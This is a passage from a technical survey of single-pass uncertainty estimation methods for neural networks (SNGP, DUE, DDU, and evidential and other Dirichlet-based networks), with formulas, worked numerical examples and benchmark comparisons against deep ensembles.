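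DUQ is still used as a baseline. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes it with σ = 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the values from the original CIFAR-10 experiments.

### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the last layer

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines spectral normalization with an output layer that produces both logits and a variance. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a normal distribution for the value of an unknown function at each input. How much one training example influences a prediction depends on a kernel, which here falls with the distance between their features:

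k(x, x′) = σ² exp( −‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2 )

The constant σ² is the kernel's amplitude. With σ² = 1 and a single noise-free training example at distance d, the variance of the prediction is 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0 at the example, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Far from the data, the predicted mean returns to zero, so the class probabilities become equal.

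An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per training example, and the cost grows with the cube of their number. SNGP uses two approximations to avoid this. The first, random Fourier features, turns the network's features into D cosine waves with random directions and offsets that never change:

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(W h(x) + b)

The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π. The product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) approximates k(x, x′), and the approximation improves as D grows. Liu and colleagues used D = 1,024. Each logit is a weighted sum of the cosines, φ(x)ᵀβ, so the network trains in the usual way.

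The second approximation supplies the variance. It is the Laplace approximation described earlier, applied only to the weights β. With two classes and a standard normal prior, the covariance matrix Σ of these weights and the resulting variance of the logit are:

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

The sum on the right of the first line runs over the training examples, and pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. Each example adds certainty about the weights its prediction depends on. The variance is therefore low for inputs whose pattern of cosines resembles those of the training examples and high for inputs with an unusual pattern. The training program can compute the sum during its last pass through the data.

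### A temperature for each input

SNGP's final probabilities should average over the possible values of the logits. The 2020 version drew ten random values from the last layer's distribution, which is cheap because the rest of the network runs only once. The 2022 version uses a formula that Liu and colleagues found to work about as well:

p = softmax( z(x) / √(1 + (π/8) · v(x)) )

This is temperature scaling with a temperature that depends on the input:

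T(x) = √(1 + (π/8) · v(x))

Suppose two inputs have the same two-class confidence of 0.90, which corresponds to a logit gap of 2.197. The first is close to the training data and has a variance near 0, so its temperature is about 1 and its confidence stays at 0.90. The second is far from the data and has a variance of 8, so its temperature is √(1 + π) = 2.04, which lowers the gap to 1.08 and the confidence to about 0.75.

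Unlike a single temperature, SNGP can give different confidences to inputs that the original network scored the same. In the earlier example, an ensemble gave two kinds of input 0.7 and 0.9, while a single network gave both 0.9. SNGP could match the ensemble if the first kind had a variance of about 14.6 and the second a variance near 0. It could therefore reduce refinement error, provided that the less certain inputs are also farther from the training data. If both kinds are equally close to the training data, their variances will be similar and SNGP will be unable to separate them.

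The formula keeps every T(x) at or above 1, so the variance can lower confidence but cannot raise it. Like ordinary temperature scaling, the formula cannot change the predicted class.

The size of the correction depends on the kernel's amplitude. With an amplitude and prior variance of 1, the variance cannot go much above 1, so T(x) stays below about 1.2. Liu and colleagues therefore fit the amplitude by minimizing NLL on a small held-out set, which means SNGP needs held-out data just as temperature scaling does. They note that the amplitude works much like an ordinary temperature, and that it has little effect on OOD detection because it barely changes the ranking of inputs.

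### SNGP against ten networks

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with ensembles of ten networks. They used a WideResNet for the CIFAR images, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and the language model BERT for CLINC, a set of chatbot requests covering 150 services. For the OOD test, they gave the CIFAR networks images of house numbers and the CLINC networks requests outside the 150 services.

| Data and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | OOD AUROC |
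|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | 95.8% | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, SNGP | 95.7% | 0.149 | 0.017 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, ten networks | 96.4% | 0.124 | 0.011 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100, one network | 80.4% | 0.941 | 0.107 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100, SNGP | 80.3% | 0.761 | 0.030 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, ten networks | 82.5% | 0.674 | 0.041 | 0.812 |
| ImageNet, one network | 76.2% | 0.939 | 0.032 | – |
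| ImageNet, SNGP | 76.1% | 0.93 | 0.013 | – |
| ImageNet, ten networks | 77.9% | 0.857 | 0.017 | – |
| CLINC, one network | 96.5% | 3.559 | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| CLINC, SNGP | 96.6% | 1.218 | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| CLINC, ten networks | 97.5% | 1.062 | 0.013 | 0.964 |

The ensemble had better accuracy and NLL on all four datasets. SNGP had lower ECE on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and higher AUROC in all three OOD tests, but it hardly improved NLL on ImageNet. In classifying bacteria from their DNA, SNGP again had worse NLL than the ensemble (0.417 against 0.373), but the two were nearly tied at detecting unknown species (0.672 and 0.671).

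Some of SNGP's gains in NLL and ECE over a single network may come from ordinary temperature scaling, because its amplitude was fitted on held-out data, while Liu and colleagues mention no fitted temperature in describing the other methods. In Ashukha and colleagues' experiments, a single temperature-scaled WideResNet had an NLL of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.797 on CIFAR-100. SNGP did worse on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100. The networks and training differed, so this comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that SNGP is much better than temperature scaling on familiar images.

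The OOD results are more convincing, since a single temperature has little effect on how images rank by uncertainty. But they depend on how much the new images differ from the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced the house numbers with CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like CIFAR-10, the ensemble had the higher AUROC (0.914 against 0.902). It also had the higher AUROC when CIFAR-100 was the training set and CIFAR-10 supplied the new images (0.814 against 0.798).

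These figures use the highest class probability as the score, and the choice of score affects the results. The 2020 paper used a score that depends on the overall size of the logits, which softmax partly discards. With that score, SNGP beat the ensemble on similar images as well as on house numbers. That comparison used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), so its numbers are not directly comparable with the AUROC figures. In the 2022 experiments, switching to the same score raised SNGP's AUROC on house numbers from 0.960 to 0.984.

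#### Which part does the work

Liu and colleagues also tested the Gaussian process layer without spectral normalization. This version did about as well as SNGP on images, although it should have done clearly worse if preserving distances is as important as the theory implies. On CIFAR-10 it had the same NLL as SNGP and a slightly higher AUROC on house numbers (0.964), and on CIFAR-100 it was only slightly worse. Removing spectral normalization did much more harm on the chatbot requests, where it raised the NLL from 1.218 to 3.594 and lowered the AUROC from 0.969 to 0.941.

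In the 2020 experiments, spectral normalization had a larger effect on CIFAR-10, lowering NLL from 0.221 to 0.138. The difference may be due to the kernel amplitude, which appears only in the 2022 formulas. Fitting it could have corrected overconfidence that spectral normalization reduced in the 2020 experiments. Whatever the reason, the case for distance-preserving features is weaker for images than that for a distance-aware output layer.

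#### Speed, and ensembles of SNGP

The 2020 paper also measured the time per prediction.

| Network and data | One network | SNGP | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.9 ms | 6.3 ms | 38.1 ms |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 5.2 ms | 6.9 ms | 42.1 ms |
| BERT, CLINC | 10.4 ms | 17.4 ms | 84.5 ms |

SNGP took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as an ordinary network and was five to six times faster than the ensemble. The speedup over a more typical ensemble of five networks would be about half as large.

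Users with enough compute for several networks can also build an ensemble of SNGPs. An ensemble of ten lowered the NLL on CIFAR-100 from 0.761 to 0.635, which suggests that averaging different networks still helps when each one is distance-aware. On ImageNet, averaging lowered the NLL from 0.93 to 0.851 but raised the ECE from 0.013 to 0.039, as one would expect if each SNGP was already well calibrated and averaging made the ensemble underconfident.

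### DUE: a few points that stand for the data

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2021 method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), approximates the Gaussian process differently from SNGP. They object that SNGP's random cosines lose a key property of the exact model. A cosine wave does not fade with distance, so every training example can lower the variance far away from it, and with enough data the variance goes to zero everywhere. In a one-dimensional test, SNGP was very uncertain in a gap between the data when trained on 1,000 points, but as certain there as near the data when trained on a million points from the same distribution.

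DUE instead summarizes the training set with m inducing points, which are artificial examples placed among the features. Training moves these points and learns the function's mean values m_Z and their covariance S at each of them. It does so by maximizing a lower bound on how probable the model makes the training labels. If k_Z holds the kernel values between x and the inducing points, and K_Z holds those among the points themselves, the variance at x is:

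v(x) = k(x, x) − k_Zᵀ K_Z⁻¹ (K_Z − S) K_Z⁻¹ k_Z

For an input far from every inducing point, the kernel values k_Z between the input and the inducing points are close to zero, so the variance returns to its maximum, k(x, x), however many training examples there were. Using m inducing points also reduces the number of operations in the matrix calculations from the order of N³ to m²N for N training examples. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took about 3% longer than for an ordinary network.

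| Method | Relative training time | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC vs. house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Five networks | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 |

The difference in AUROC between DUE and the ensemble is within the reported errors, but DUE was a full percentage point less accurate. The comparison does not include NLL or ECE, so it provides little evidence on whether DUE's probabilities are as good as an ensemble's.

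Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the bi-Lipschitz condition on SV-DKL, an older Gaussian process method. Its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, with unconstrained features and 0.959 with constrained ones. But the unconstrained network was a VGG and the constrained one was a WideResNet, so the architecture changed along with the constraint. Liu and colleagues used a WideResNet both with and without the constraint and found almost no difference on images. Residual connections may therefore do more to prevent collapse than the limit on the weights.

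DUE also works for regression (predicting a number instead of a class), which DUQ's loss does not allow. In a test on data from about 750 infants, models predicted how much each child would benefit from a treatment and passed the most uncertain 10% of cases to an expert. DUE's average error on the rest was 0.48, against 0.76 for an ensemble of five. This was partly because DUE predicted better, since its error was also lower when the cases for the expert were chosen at random (0.91 against 1.14). But choosing cases by uncertainty instead of at random cut DUE's error by 47% and the ensemble's by 33%, so DUE's uncertainty estimates were probably more useful too.

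### Bayesian last layers

DUQ, SNGP and DUE all require changes to the network before training, whereas last-layer Laplace works on a network that is already trained. Like SNGP, it fits a distribution over the output layer's weights, but it uses the network's ordinary last layer and keeps the features fixed. With two classes, the logit's variance is h(x)ᵀΣh(x), and the user can apply the same input-dependent temperature as in SNGP.

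Gillis and Trappenberg say the approach fixes a known fault of ordinary networks, whose confidence can approach 1 as an input moves away from the data. For an input with a logit of 2 and a variance of 2, the formula lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.82. If the input's features become ten times larger, the logit rises to 20 and the variance to 200. An ordinary network's confidence is then almost 1, while the corrected confidence is 0.904 and never exceeds 0.905, however large the features become.

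This prevents extreme confidence but does not make the network behave like a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel. In the example, the corrected confidence still rises as the input moves away from the training data, when it should fall toward 0.5. The variance depends on the size and direction of the features, and only indirectly on how close they are to the training examples.

Gillis and Trappenberg's timeline of methods also lists two newer kinds of last layer, both from 2024. Variational Bayesian last layers learn the distribution over the last layer's weights during training, instead of fitting it afterward, and need only one pass. Repulsive last-layer ensembles put several output layers on one shared network and push their predictions apart, so the most computationally demanding part of the network runs only once. These were the newest entries in the survey's group of last-layer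 and single-pass methods, although the survey appeared in 2026.

All these methods depend on the network's features. If a network gives a familiar and an unfamiliar input the same features, any last layer will give them the same output, even if it has a distribution over its weights. A deep ensemble is partly protected because its members learn different features and may not all discard the same information. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly rate the best single-pass methods highly for OOD detection, but find the strongest uncertainty estimates overall among methods that train several complete networks. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) similarly reports that single-pass methods detect OOD data well but are poorly calibrated on shifted data.

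Recent work has not removed this dependence. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) name it as a limitation of DUQ, SNGP and a related method, DDU, which measures the density of features. Their alternative switches randomly between activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps inside a network, and measures how much the predictions vary. It trains one network but normally uses five forward passes, so it needs less training and memory than a five-member ensemble but no less compute per prediction.

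## Uncertainty from feature density and from predicted Dirichlet distributions

DUQ, SNGP and DUE all replace the softmax layer with something more complicated. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues asked whether well-behaved features are enough without this change. Their method, DDU, keeps the softmax layer and adds a separate score for how common an input's features are among the training examples. Other researchers have trained networks to predict a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible class probabilities rather than a single list. Both approaches need only one forward pass and aim to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

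### How DDU works

DDU starts from a network with residual connections and spectral normalization, which are there to limit feature collapse. The network trains on the usual loss. The user then takes these steps:

1. Run every training example through the network once and store its features h(x).
2. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of the features, and the class's share π_c of the training examples.
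3. For a new input, compute the density of its features under the resulting mixture of normal distributions: q(h) = Σ_c π_c · N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)
4. Compute the entropy of the softmax probabilities, after temperature scaling if desired.

Low feature density indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and the user should then disregard the softmax output. If the density is high, the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. Fitting the normal distributions to the features requires no further training and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

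Suppose a network has one feature and two equally common classes, A and B. The feature has a mean of 0 for A and 4 for B, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

| Feature value | Logarithm of the density | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | −2.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −19.6 | above 0.9999 |

At 10, the classifier is almost certain of B, and only the density reveals that the input is six standard deviations from anything typical of B. At 2, the input is only a little unusual but it is ambiguous, and the class probabilities show that ambiguity much more clearly than the density does.

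The probabilities in this table come from the normal distributions themselves. Mukhoti and colleagues still advise keeping DDU's softmax layer, because the settings that best describe how features are distributed generally don't give the best class probabilities.

They also explain why the softmax entropy of one network is an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. In an earlier example, an ensemble gave two inputs the same average probability of 0.7, but its members disagreed only on the first. Their mean entropy is lower on that input, so at least one member must be more certain about it than about the second. For example, the member that gave the first input a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325 nats on that input and 0.611 on the second. A user who had only that network would rank the first input as safer, even though it has more epistemic uncertainty.

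### DDU against ensembles

Mukhoti and colleagues trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured how well several scores detected images from other datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a low-resolution subset of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 25 runs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs. Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs. Tiny ImageNet |
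|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| SNGP, entropy | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU, density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Five networks, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| Five networks, disagreement | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.828 |

DDU matched or beat the ensemble in four of the five tests, though only the difference on CIFAR-100 against house numbers is large. The small differences are weak evidence, because scores for the same baseline can differ by more than that between papers. For example, on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the ensemble of five scored 0.977 here, but an ensemble of ten scored 0.947 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

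The ensemble was still more accurate than DDU, at 96.6% against 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 82.8% against 81.0% on CIFAR-100. After temperature scaling, it also had a slightly lower ECE on both datasets (0.008 against 0.009 on CIFAR-10, and 0.033 against 0.041 on CIFAR-100).

On ImageNet, the unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O. DDU with a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.713, while an ensemble of three scored 0.603 with entropy and 0.624 with disagreement. The single network's entropy scored 0.514, barely above chance. But ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the test is unusually hard for any score based on softmax outputs. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU scored only 0.543, below an ensemble's 0.606. DDU therefore depends on the network's design, while an ensemble can use almost any design.

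#### Choosing what to label

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU in active learning, where a model selects which examples a person should label next. The best choices have high epistemic uncertainty, because the model learns little from labels for inherently ambiguous images. Starting with 20 labeled MNIST digits, each method selected five more at a time. DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 when it selected images by disagreement and 185 when it selected them by entropy, and a single softmax network needed 245.

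In a harder version, the pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the softmax network never got much above 50%. DDU also did better than the ensemble that selected images by entropy, because entropy is high for ambiguous digits too. SNGP and DUQ did clearly worse than both DDU and the ensemble that selected by disagreement. This is good evidence that density roughly tracks epistemic uncertainty, at least on simple images.

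A simpler experiment supports this. When the researchers trained on 1%, 2% and 10% of a dataset of clear and ambiguous digits, the density of the test images rose with the amount of training data, while their softmax entropy stayed about the same. Both results are what the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty require.

### Familiar inputs with wrong answers

Density measures how common an input's features are, not how well those features determine the answer. Suppose the two class means in the one-feature example are 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 4, so that the classes overlap heavily. At 0.5, the density is 0.352 and either class is equally likely. At −1, the density is only 0.148, but class A has a probability of 0.82. Someone who rejected low-density inputs would therefore reject the input at −1 and keep the one at 0.5, even though the answer at 0.5 is more doubtful.

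Mukhoti and colleagues observed a milder form of this with their digit images, where the feature densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped. Conversely, a network can correctly classify a dog photographed from an unusual angle even when the image has a low feature density.

Density can still catch mistakes that come from unfamiliar content. In a test on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of a photograph, DDU did better than an ensemble of three networks on measures of how well uncertainty identified mislabeled pixels. In one photograph, the network mislabeled a large patch that had low feature density, while softmax entropy was high only along the edges of objects. DDU took 264 milliseconds per image and the ensemble took 876.

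DDU gives the user a feature density and a softmax entropy but does not combine them into one probability. Unlike SNGP, it leaves the softmax probabilities of an unfamiliar input unchanged. DDU's NLL is therefore that of the underlying temperature-scaled network, and the density cannot make up for the ensemble's better NLL on familiar data. For selective prediction, the user has to decide how to weigh low density against high entropy.

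### Mahalanobis scores and MIR

An older method from 2018 gives all classes the same covariance matrix Σ and scores an input by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

d(x)² = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another has 0.5, a difference of 2 counts as one standard deviation in the first and four in the second. The original method also altered the inputs slightly, combined scores from several layers, and used examples of unfamiliar data for tuning. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that it needed these extras because nothing constrained its features.

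In experiments, a separate covariance matrix for each class gave a higher AUROC than a shared one, except when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. But separate matrices need much more data and memory. A WideResNet with 640 features needs 205,120 distinct numbers per class, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from so few examples can't be inverted without an adjustment, such as adding a small constant to its diagonal. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the matrices contain about 2.1 billion distinct numbers, about 80 times the number of weights in the network. With this many classes, DDU needs fewer forward passes than an ensemble but can use more memory.

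MIR, another density method, addresses feature collapse through reconstruction instead of limits on the weights. During training, a second network reconstructs each input from its features, and the loss includes the reconstruction error. In the earlier example where the label depends only on x₁, an ordinary classifier can discard x₂, but MIR has to keep it to reconstruct the input. After training, the user no longer needs the second network and fits a density to the features, as in DDU. However, the loss includes reconstruction error only for training examples, so an unfamiliar input can still have familiar features.

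### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to every possible list of class probabilities p. It has one positive parameter αₖ per class:

D(p | α) ∝ Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

If S is the sum of the parameters, the average probability of class k is αₖ/S, and its variance is:

Var(pₖ) = αₖ(S − αₖ) / (S²(S + 1))

The ratios between the Dirichlet parameters set the average prediction, and their sum sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around it. With three classes, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class an average probability of one third. In the first case, every possible list of class probabilities is equally likely, and each class probability has a standard deviation of 0.24. In the second, the probabilities are almost always close to one third, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A user could read (1, 1, 1) as complete uncertainty about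 the class probabilities and (100, 100, 100) as confidence that the three classes are about equally likely.

A list drawn from the distribution plays the same role as one ensemble member's prediction. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, note that such a network can emulate an ensemble and give the same measures of uncertainty without sampling. Entropy therefore splits into mean entropy and disagreement here too. The table gives the results in nats, with a confident prediction for comparison.

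| Parameters | Average prediction | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |
| (298, 1, 1) | 0.993, 0.003, 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.003 |

Even for a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1, 1), most of the entropy counts as aleatoric, because most lists of class probabilities drawn from this flat distribution spread the probability across several classes. The epistemic part is more useful for ranking inputs than as an absolute amount.

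### Three ways to train the network

#### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with an output layer that gives a non-negative number eₖ, which they call evidence, for each class. The Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1. Their measure of uncertainty is K/S, the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters. With three classes, parameters of (1, 1, 1) mean no evidence and an uncertainty of 1, while (100, 100, 100) means evidence of 99 for each class and an uncertainty of 0.01.

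The training loss is the expected squared error of a list of probabilities drawn from the distribution. With yₖ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and p̂ₖ = αₖ/S, it comes to:

Σₖ [ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1) ]

The first term is the error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance. If the true class has evidence of 4 and the other two have none, the loss is 0.179. The loss falls to 0.005 if the true class has evidence of 40.

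A penalty discourages evidence for wrong classes. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the predicted Dirichlet distribution, with the true class's parameter reset to 1, to the flat Dirichlet distribution. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, which keeps the network from converging too early to predicting no evidence.

To illustrate the method, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high confidence in both cases. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply beyond about 50 degrees. But its loss does not directly train it to be uncertain about inputs unlike the training data, so this behavior is not guaranteed.

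#### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, train a network on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, each with a target Dirichlet distribution. For a familiar image of class y, the target has a parameter of 1 + ν for class y and 1 for every other class, where ν is a large number such as 100. For an unfamiliar image, every parameter is 1. The loss measures the divergence between the target and predicted distributions.

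The 2019 version reversed the direction of this divergence. Suppose 70% of people label a type of image a cat and 30% label it a dog. In the original direction, the network is trained to cover two sharp peaks, at "certainly a cat" and "certainly a dog". A single Dirichlet distribution can do this only by spreading out, which makes an ambiguous image look unfamiliar. In the reversed direction, the best prediction with ν = 100 is a Dirichlet with parameters (71, 31), which is fairly narrow and centered on a 70% probability of "cat".

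The need for unfamiliar examples is a serious drawback because nobody can collect every kind of input a model might receive. A network trained to be uncertain about one unfamiliar dataset might not be uncertain about another.

#### Posterior networks

Posterior networks, which Bertrand Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoid this requirement by computing the parameters from a learned density:

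αₖ(x) = 1 + Nₖ · q(h(x) | k)

Here Nₖ is the number of training examples in class k, and q(h | k) is the density of that class's features. The density comes from a normalizing flow, a network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. With 5,000 examples, a density of 0.02 gives a parameter of 101, while a density of one in a million gives 1.005. The prediction is therefore close to (1, 1, 1) wherever the density is close to zero for every class. This method resembles DDU, except that a posterior network trains the density along with the classifier and converts it into counts.

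### Why the losses may not teach epistemic uncertainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that labels do not contain the information these networks need. An ordinary classifier can learn that class A has probability 0.7 because about 70% of similar cases are labelled A. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, a network would need a sample of probabilities, but the true probability for a given input is a single fixed number. A learner's uncertainty about that number should depend on how much data it was trained on, which cannot be determined from any individual label.

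They illustrate this with coin tosses. Suppose 7 of 10 tosses are heads. A Bayesian who starts from a flat distribution arrives at the parameters (8, 4), with a standard deviation of 0.13 for the probability of heads. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.014. A learner that minimizes the expected squared error or log-loss of a randomly drawn probability does best to put all its weight on exactly 0.7, because these losses are convex and spreading the weight out can only increase the expected loss. The learner therefore reports complete certainty about the probability of heads in both cases.

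Adding a penalty for departing from a flat distribution prevents this, but the penalty's weight λ then controls the uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues point out that the penalty applies to every training example, so its influence does not fade as the data grow, as an ordinary Bayesian prior's does.

They also offer proofs that λ can be too large for uncertainty to disappear with unlimited data, or so small that the learner is always certain. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in both of these proofs, which treat the entropy of a single point as zero when it is minus infinity. They conclude that the claim about small λ does not survive the correction, but they prove a stronger version of the claim about large λ. For any positive λ, prior networks with the reversed divergence and posterior networks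 have the same best prediction:

α(x) = 1 + p(y | x) / λ

Here p(y | x) is the list of true class probabilities. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so with λ = 0.01 and true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the best prediction is (71, 31) however much data the network has seen. With λ = 1, it is (1.7, 1.3), which also lowers the estimated probability of the first class from about 0.70 to 0.57. The user's choice of λ therefore affects both the epistemic and the aleatoric estimates. The squared-error loss of evidential deep learning also leads to a fixed target, although that target has no such simple formula. However, Shen and colleagues analyze a penalty on all evidence, while Sensoy and colleagues' original penalty excludes evidence for the true class.

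Bengs and colleagues' coin-toss simulations are less damaging than the theory. With λ = 0.1 and a fair coin, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000, compared with about 10 for a flat distribution. These numbers match a penalty applied once to the whole dataset. If it were applied once per toss, the best distribution would settle at a fixed width instead of continuing to narrow. A possible remedy is therefore to make λ inversely proportional to the number of examples. For the coin, λ = 1/n after n tosses gives exactly the Bayesian answer.

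Bengs and colleagues mention reducing λ but object that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. The remedy is also harder to apply to images than to coins because the relevant number of examples differs between inputs. For example, a network may have seen thousands of cats but only three foxes.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose judging the predicted distributions against a reference distribution, which describes how predictions would vary among networks each trained on a new training set of the same size from the same source. They prove that the distribution an evidential network learns can differ from this reference, with the result depending on λ. An ensemble does not match the reference exactly either, because its members share a single training set, but it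 does measure variation between trained networks.

### Testing the objection

Shen and colleagues trained several of these methods on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the average epistemic uncertainty on familiar test images hardly changed. This result is the opposite of what Mukhoti and colleagues saw with DDU. It is more convincing evidence than the proofs alone, because real training might have stopped well short of the theoretical best prediction.

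They argue that these methods often detect unfamiliar images well because training drives the sum of the parameters up to about 1/λ on familiar data, while the sum may stay lower elsewhere. Energy-based detectors, an older family, work in nearly the same way by using the overall size of a classifier's outputs. Two experiments support this explanation. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 improved detection on CIFAR-10, although the data had not changed. Replacing the usual loss with a simple squared error on the logarithms of the parameters gave similar results.

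The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, using the epistemic part of the entropy as the score. Belief matching uses the log-loss and a penalty, without unfamiliar examples or a learned density. The last row shows a single network trained to copy the predictions of 100 separately trained networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs. Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs. Tiny ImageNet |
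|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.687 | 0.737 |
| Prior network | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.616 |
| Posterior network | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.874 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| Copy of an ensemble | 0.958 | 0.890 | 0.781 | 0.766 |

Neither training on unfamiliar examples nor learning a density gave a clear advantage over belief matching. The prior network did poorly on CIFAR-10 even though it had trained on CIFAR-100 images as examples of unfamiliar data. Shen and colleagues traced part of this to batch normalization, and the network did better without it. When they limited a posterior network to two features so they could plot them, the unfamiliar images overlapped with the familiar ones. The density was low in the empty regions, as intended, but few unfamiliar images were there.

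Shen and colleagues did not include an ordinary ensemble in these tests. The nearest comparison is with Mukhoti and colleagues' ensembles of five networks, whose disagreement scored 0.972 and 0.909 in the two CIFAR-10 tests and 0.770 and 0.828 in the two CIFAR-100 tests. Evidential deep learning scored nearly as high on CIFAR-10 against house numbers but 0.05 to 0.09 lower in the other three tests. On CIFAR-100 it also scored below the entropy of Mukhoti and colleagues' single softmax network. But Mukhoti and colleagues used larger networks, and Shen and colleagues trained on only 80% of the training images, so the comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of the Dirichlet methods.

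Training a network to copy an ensemble avoids the theoretical objection because the network learns from many lists of probabilities instead of single labels. Shen and colleagues also trained a network to copy 100 models, each trained on a different random 80% of the training data. The network's epistemic uncertainty on familiar images fell steadily as the training set grew, which did not happen with the other methods. This approach requires training the 100 models first.

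### Replies and newer versions

Defenders of evidential methods have mostly responded by making weaker claims about them. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of how to infer the relevance of search results from users' clicks, acknowledges that its training does not in theory lead to the right distribution. It repeats the argument that practitioners should treat evidential learning as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its loss includes a term that favors spread-out distributions, and training stops early, before the distribution can collapse to a point.

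This defense is reasonable if the user only needs to rank inputs. Even Shen and colleagues accept that these methods detect unfamiliar data efficiently, and that task doesn't depend on the absolute amount of uncertainty. The defense is weaker if the user is deciding whether to collect more data, because the estimate may not change after the new data arrive. Stopping early also makes the amount of uncertainty depend on when training ends, which is about as arbitrary as making it depend on λ.

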